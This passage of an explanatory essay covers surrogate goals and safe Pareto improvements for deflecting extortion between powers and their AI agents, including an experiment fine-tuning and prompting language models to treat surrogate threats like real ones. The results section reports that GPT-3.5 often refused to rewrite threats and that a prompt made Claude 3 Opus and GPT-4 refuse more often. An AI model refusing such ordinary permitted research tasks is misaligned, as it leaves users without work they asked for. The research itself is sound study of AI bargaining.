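They would also have to decide what to prohibit. A ban on threats requires courts to judge what the neighbor would otherwise have done. A ban on factory farms avoids that question and protects animals on farms that nobody built for extortion. But a neighbor that wants meat would lose something by accepting a ban on factory farms, and would probably demand compensation that the first power couldn't easily distinguish from an extortion payment.

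In an online debate about s-risks, one participant argued that reducing our civilization's vulnerability to extortion does less good than working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because if alignment succeeds, people and their AI systems can study extortion later with much better tools. The argument allows for an exception, since if alignment fails, that could commit us to a mistaken way of responding to threats. Commitment races are another reason for doubt, since a policy against paying protects a power only from threateners that learn of it before they commit. The same participant guessed that people worried about s-risks might do somewhat more good by spreading a strong commitment to resisting extortion than by spreading concern about suffering.

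## Redirecting threats toward a harmless goal

Even a target with a good policy for refusing demands will sometimes meet a threatener that misjudges it and carries out the threat, as when the neighbor builds the farms. Some researchers have therefore looked for a way to make carrying out a threat harmless. They suggest that the target adopt a *surrogate goal*, an aversion to something it has never minded, so that threateners aim at that instead.

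In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her. She changes her values so that she also hates the existence of any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. If this works, Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice dreads the sphere as much as death, so she may still pay. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a platinum sphere and Alice stays alive.

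Humans can rarely change their values on purpose, though Baumann wonders whether outrage at the burning of flags or holy books works a little like a surrogate goal. He thinks surrogate goals suit AI systems better, since their designers could include one from the start.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's post introduced the name. Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar in an article on "hyperexistential" risks, or risks of outcomes worse than extinction. He wanted to protect against an AI that ends up maximizing what its makers most want to avoid, but he concluded that the approach would fail, for a reason discussed below.

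### The threat game with a surrogate

Suppose the first power lets an AI agent handle its foreign affairs. The power looks for something the neighbor could do that takes about as many resources as the farms but harms nobody, such as burning fuel in empty space. It then builds the agent to respond to "pay or we burn the fuel" exactly as it would to "pay or we build the farms". Finally, it arranges for the fuel threat to take slightly fewer resources to carry out than the farm threat, so that the neighbor prefers it, and shows the neighbor what it has done.

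With this option added, Clifton's threat game has these payoffs, with the first power's real payoff first in each pair:

| | Threat to build farms | Threat to burn fuel | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Agent refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

If the agent refuses and the neighbor burns the fuel, the first power loses nothing, but the agent decides as if the loss were 10. If the neighbor again makes ten threats and three succeed, the targets' total loss falls from 85 units to the 15 they pay, and the neighbor's profit rises from 1 unit to 1.7.

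The surrogate doesn't reduce the number of threats. It may even increase it slightly, because a threat is now worthwhile to the neighbor at a 27.5 percent chance of payment instead of 28.6 percent. The first power also has to keep handing over real resources to prevent something it doesn't mind, because if the agent gave in less often to threats involving fuel, the neighbor would go back to threatening farms.

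The first power could leave out the discount and instead make the agent slightly less willing to give in to farm threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) mention this option in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, but warn that a threatener that fails to notice the surrogate will still threaten the original goal, and the agent will then respond differently from how its principal would have wanted.

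Baumann also considers a surrogate goal that the target would be glad to see violated. For example, the first power's agent could be horrified by sanctuaries for rescued animals, so a neighbor carrying out its threat would have to build some. He calls this version especially brittle. The agent might also obstruct sanctuaries in ordinary life, unless only threats triggered its aversion.

### Safe Pareto improvements

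*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalizes surrogate goals to other conflicts. It examines when a change is guaranteed to be a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that it leaves nobody worse off, even if nobody can predict how the conflict would otherwise have gone.

In one example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield, and whether to send an army or only the country's leader. A country with an army can invade one without, so both commissions choose armies, and if both also demand the desert, there is a devastating war. The parliaments don't know what their commissions will decide, but they can jointly instruct them to send only the leaders and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were the war. The commissions then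 face the same choice as before under different labels. If they would have gone to war, the two leaders both claim the desert and nobody dies.

Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one. Otherwise, one country could quietly send an army against an unarmed opponent.

Let $\Gamma$ be the original game and $\Gamma^s$ the game the representatives play under the new instructions. Let $\Pi$ stand for whatever outcome the representatives reach, and $u_i$ for the real payoff to player $i$. The new instructions are a *safe Pareto improvement* if, with certainty and for every player,

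$$u_i(\Pi(\Gamma^s)) \ge u_i(\Pi(\Gamma))$$

This is a stronger requirement than being better on average, and it lets the players agree without estimating how likely war was. They must assume two things about their representatives. First, representatives never choose a strategy if some alternative is better whatever the others do, and removing such strategies doesn't change how they play. Second, representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the strategies and the scale of the payoffs.

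Players can make these arrangements stable if each can read the other's instructions, as in Clifton's program games. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can be an equilibrium between such programs, as long as the original game would have given each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Under their two assumptions, however, deciding whether an improvement exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

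*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) further studies how to infer such improvements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers players who do assign probabilities to what the others will do, and proves a limit on what renegotiation can guarantee them.

The guarantee doesn't quite cover the first power and its neighbor. If burning fuel costs the neighbor exactly as much as building farms, and the neighbor agrees to threaten only the fuel, the new game is a copy of the old one and neither side can end up worse off. Without that agreement, the neighbor has no reason to prefer the fuel. The discount gives it a reason, but then the games are no longer exact copies, and the neighbor may threaten slightly more often. The first power therefore accepts a small risk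 of extra demands to avoid the farms. This seems worthwhile when the farms are terrible, though it isn't strictly safe.

### Testing the idea on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary one. They knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals. In their surrogate threat, the threatener threatens to burn money, and they wanted the model to care about this exactly as much as if the threatener spent the same amount on harming the model's user.

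They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a restaurant owner called David has declined to buy a listing in a fraudulent business directory. The company behind it threatens to spend a certain sum spreading damaging rumors about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless version that a sensible agent should ignore, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

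The researchers compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on examples in which it answers surrogate threats as it would have answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether a text contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten text. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
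- A variant of the three-step procedure uses a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

The three-step procedure uses separate conversations so that the model making the decision never sees the surrogate threat. A model that knows it is facing a surrogate threat may also know that nobody will be harmed, and so may be less willing to give in.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. For each scenario, the researchers collected 20 answers and calculated how often the model gave in. Comparing two such frequencies is harder than it looks. If a model gives in half the time to both kinds of threat, chance alone makes the squared difference between the two frequencies average 0.025, as if they differed by about 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted the expected effect of chance:

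$$(\bar X - \bar Y)^2 - \frac{s_X^2}{20} - \frac{s_Y^2}{20}$$

$\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ are the two frequencies, and $s_X^2$ and $s_Y^2$ measure how much the individual answers vary. The estimate can be slightly negative when the true difference is close to zero.

They also checked for side effects. An agent that hates burning money might, for example, waste its user's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. To test for this, they wrote 1,216 scenarios in which somebody could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. They also ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

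| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Change in behavior when there is no threat | Effect on standard ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | Large drops for some models |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points | Little or none |
| Three steps, with or without a trained rewriter | Close second | 1 to 5 points | Little or none |

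Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and neither made the models generally more willing to give in to pointless threats. The simple prompt changed responses to ordinary threats more, and its effect on responses to pointless ones was inconsistent. It also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but it didn't lower GPT-4's scores. Tests of truthfulness and of agreement with statements about various personalities and aims showed few changes, though the simple prompt made GPT-4 refuse far more often. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step procedure because it has the fewest side effects.

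GPT-3.5 was an exception because it often refused to rewrite threats and produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than using answers from the more capable GPT-4, perhaps because its own answers were closer to the behavior the researchers wanted to preserve.

The models' ordinary behavior came partly from their instructions. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the experiment trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. The experiments show that a model can respond to one kind of threat the way it responds to another, but they provide little evidence about whether its original response was wise.

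The models are also old. The researchers fine-tuned them in April 2024, and newer models may follow a simple prompt more reliably. The scenarios allowed only two responses, giving in or not. In practice, a target of negative advertising could answer with its own campaign, and the equivalent response to burning money is unclear. A real threat may also affect a third party that the surrogate does not affect.

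Most importantly for extortion, no threatener was choosing what to threaten. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. Until somebody does this, we know that some models can be made to respond as the theory requires, but not that threateners would threaten the harmless goal instead.

### When the original goal is still the better target

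The neighbor knows better than the first power which threats it could easily carry out. It might own cheap farmland, or have allies who would punish it for cruelty but wouldn't mind a bonfire. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that a surrogate may look like the better target to the first power while the neighbor privately finds the farms easier to threaten. The obvious remedy is a bigger discount, but this also strengthens the neighbor's bargaining position.

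Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this tradeoff. Let $\theta_O$ be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal and $\theta_S$ its payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate, both normally negative. The threatener chooses the surrogate if $\theta_S > \theta_O$. If a threat does harm $T$ and the threatener carries it out with probability $p$, the surrogate saves the target, on average,

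$$p\,T\,P(\theta_S > \theta_O)$$

Using Nash's bargaining solution, Baumann estimates that the target's weaker position loses it, on average,

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,E\big[\max(\theta_S - \theta_O,\,0)\big]$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. In his example, both payoffs vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate's average is higher by $\mu$, which represents the size of the discount. With $\alpha = 1$, his formulas give:

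| Discount $\mu$ | Chance that the threatener chooses the surrogate | Average bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2.00 |

If the farms would do 100 units of harm and the neighbor would carry out its threat 10 percent of the time, a discount of 2 saves 9.2 units and loses about 1. At 1 percent, the same discount saves 0.92 units and loses 1.03, so a smaller discount is better. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful against threats that would do great harm and are reasonably likely to be carried out.

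A threatener may also be unsure how much the target minds the surrogate. It may know that Alice fears death, for example, but not how much she hates platinum spheres. Baumann (2019) shows in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* that this can put the surrogate at a serious disadvantage if the threatener particularly wants to avoid threatening somebody who doesn't care. In one of his examples, the threatener's utility from threatening a goal of vulnerability $x$ is $1 - 1/x$, which falls steeply as $x$ approaches zero. Suppose that it knows the vulnerability of the original goal exactly, while its estimate for the surrogate follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. If the logarithm of that estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the surrogate must look on average 2.7 times as vulnerable as the original before the threatener prefers it, and this rises to 55 times if the standard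 deviation is 2. Baumann doubts that a target could freely adjust these beliefs, and he isn't sure that real threateners would have such preferences.

A threatener might also target both goals at once. Alice couldn't protect herself by adopting a surrogate goal of preventing murder, because killing her would violate both goals. Even if her surrogate goal is unrelated to her survival, Bob might threaten both to kill her and to make the sphere if he wants the largest possible threat. Baumann suggests an aversion that grows with the size of the sphere, so that a threatener who wants a larger threat can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of threatening Alice's life.

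Some threateners may not want to cooperate. One that enjoys suffering would find burning fuel a poor substitute. A purely selfish one might refuse to threaten the fuel unless the first power offered a larger discount. Each time the neighbor burns fuel instead of building farms, the first power avoids a loss of 10, while the neighbor saves only 0.1. Oesterheld and Conitzer treat the choice among several safe improvements as a separate problem. They also warn that agents may retaliate against a commitment that leaves them worse off, as people do when they reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game. Baumann similarly warns that a threatener might punish a target for adopting a surrogate goal that is less attractive to threaten than the original. The punishment would fall on what the target originally cared about.

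### Would anyone believe in the surrogate?

If Bob thinks Alice is faking her hatred of platinum, he will threaten her life instead. The surrogate goal then doesn't help her, but it doesn't harm her either, as long as she still responds to death threats as she did before.

People usually learn what others value by watching what they do. Alice looks both ways before crossing the road, so Bob has good evidence that she wants to live. If she also spent her days hunting down platinum spheres, he would believe she was averse to them, but she would be wasting time and money on something she originally considered meaningless. Baumann therefore chose an object that almost never occurs naturally. But as he observes in his 2018 post, a surrogate that never affects Alice's ordinary behavior gives Bob no evidence that it exists. AI systems might avoid this dilemma by letting others inspect their goals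 directly.

An agent that has already adopted a surrogate goal also has a reason to hide it, because anyone who knows about the goal can threaten it. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the goal before adopting it.

Yudkowsky objects that once Alice truly hates the spheres, she has the same reason to protect herself from sphere threats as she originally had to protect herself from death threats. She might adopt a second surrogate to shield the first, or delete the first. Baumann agrees that she would need to commit to keeping her new values, perhaps by valuing them for their own sake, but doesn't consider the problem insurmountable. An updateless agent wouldn't have to change its values. It could respond to certain threats as if it hated the spheres, because that policy looked best in advance.

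### The temptation to stop taking threats seriously

In a 2021 critique of surrogate goals, Vojta Kovařík raises a problem that appears only when we look beyond a single threat. If carrying out threats becomes harmless, everybody has a reason to take conflict less seriously, but the method works only if they take it as seriously as before.

In his example, a caravan carries goods worth $10 through a forest full of bandits. If it gives in to armed bandits, it ends up with $3 after losses and food. If it resists, both sides suffer and its payoff is −2. The merchants promise that their caravans will respond to unarmed bandits the same way as to armed ones, so most bandits leave their weapons at home. But a caravan that gives in to unarmed bandits keeps $4, and one that resists keeps $9. Once more than half of the bandits come unarmed, a merchant does better by telling every caravan to resist.

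The merchants haven't broken their promise, since their caravans now resist armed and unarmed bandits alike. Nobody has to plan this change, because merchants whose caravans happen to resist will make more money and send out more caravans. Bandits who expect this have a reason to bring their weapons back or find other work. If they take up farming, the merchants are better off. But Kovařík points out that the same process could drive away rangers who charge caravans for keeping the forest free of monsters, which would leave everyone worse off.

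Oesterheld replied that he and others working on the idea already knew about the problem, and that it doesn't arise in every setting. An agent that immediately changes its own values makes all its later decisions using the new ones, so it has no reason to become more defiant. The problem also matters less in an isolated dispute. For example, two people could send lawyers to negotiate and sign contracts that pay each lawyer according to the substitute payoffs. A client might then beg her lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would lose money by complying. Oesterheld acknowledges the complication that she could still hire an unusually aggressive lawyer.

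Another participant in the discussion proposed a stronger promise. The merchant would first work out how often to resist in a world where all bandits carry weapons, then follow that policy whatever the bandits carry. Bandits should disarm only for merchants who make this promise. Kovařík agreed that it would solve the problem but couldn't see how humans would make it, because a world where nobody had thought of surrogates might be too different from ours for anyone to say what they would have done there. He thought the promise was more realistic for a very advanced AI.

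Kovařík concluded that surrogate goals will work in some settings and fail in others, which Oesterheld doesn't dispute. They disagree mostly about how common the favorable settings are. The first power and its neighbor may be in a favorable setting if a single AI handles all the first power's dealings and can't be replaced. But if the first power keeps choosing new ambassadors, it will be tempted to choose stubborn ones.

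### Surrogates for outside values

A surrogate for farms on the neighbor's land has to compete with harm that takes few resources to create. The first power can make its agent as averse to burning fuel as it wants, but the right level of aversion is hard to choose. If each unit of resources spent on farms does 4 units of harm, the agent should treat the burning of 100 units as a loss of 400. If the neighbor then finds a way to do 8 units of harm per unit of resources, farms become the stronger threat again, and the neighbor returns to them. But if the agent treats burning 100 units as a loss of 800 from the start, the neighbor can demand more by threatening to burn fuel than it could have by threatening to build farms.

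Baumann suggests choosing a rule that assigns a suitable surrogate goal to each situation, instead of fixing one permanently. For example, the agent could hate the burning of fuel exactly as much as it hates the worst thing the neighbor could do with that fuel. But the agent may not know what that worst thing is, especially if it is simulated suffering.

The first power can heavily discount a threat to simulate suffering inside a sealed computer. But if the surrogate is a fire that everybody can see, the neighbor can build a reputation by lighting it, so the surrogate makes a doubtful threat more credible. To avoid this, the first power would have to discount a fire that replaces the computer threat as heavily as the computer threat itself, while not discounting a fire that replaces a threat to visible farms. It would need to know which of the two the neighbor would otherwise have threatened.

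Even a visible fire can be misleading, because a power that runs a galaxy gives off vast amounts of heat anyway. The neighbor could announce that it is burning fuel while using the energy for something it wanted. It would then give up almost nothing and could make as many threats as it liked. The first power would have to check that the neighbor had really given something up, which again depends on what the neighbor would have done otherwise.

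A surrogate redirects threats, so it can prevent only farms that the threatener has no other reason to build. A neighbor that wants meat gets nothing out of burning fuel, so it will build its farms whatever the first power's agent pretends to hate.

Redirecting threats is harder when several powers care about the same animals. If ten powers hate factory farms and only one adopts a surrogate, the neighbor can still frighten all ten by threatening farms but only one by threatening fuel. Baumann describes the same problem for a family whose members all want Alice to live but choose different surrogates. The ten powers would need to adopt the same surrogate, and they might not agree on one. Each might prefer a rarer surrogate that attracted fewer threats, or a more common one if its other holders were strong enough to stop people from threatening it. Powers whose values only partly overlap would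 have another reason to choose separately, since sharing a surrogate could expose them to threats meant for others.
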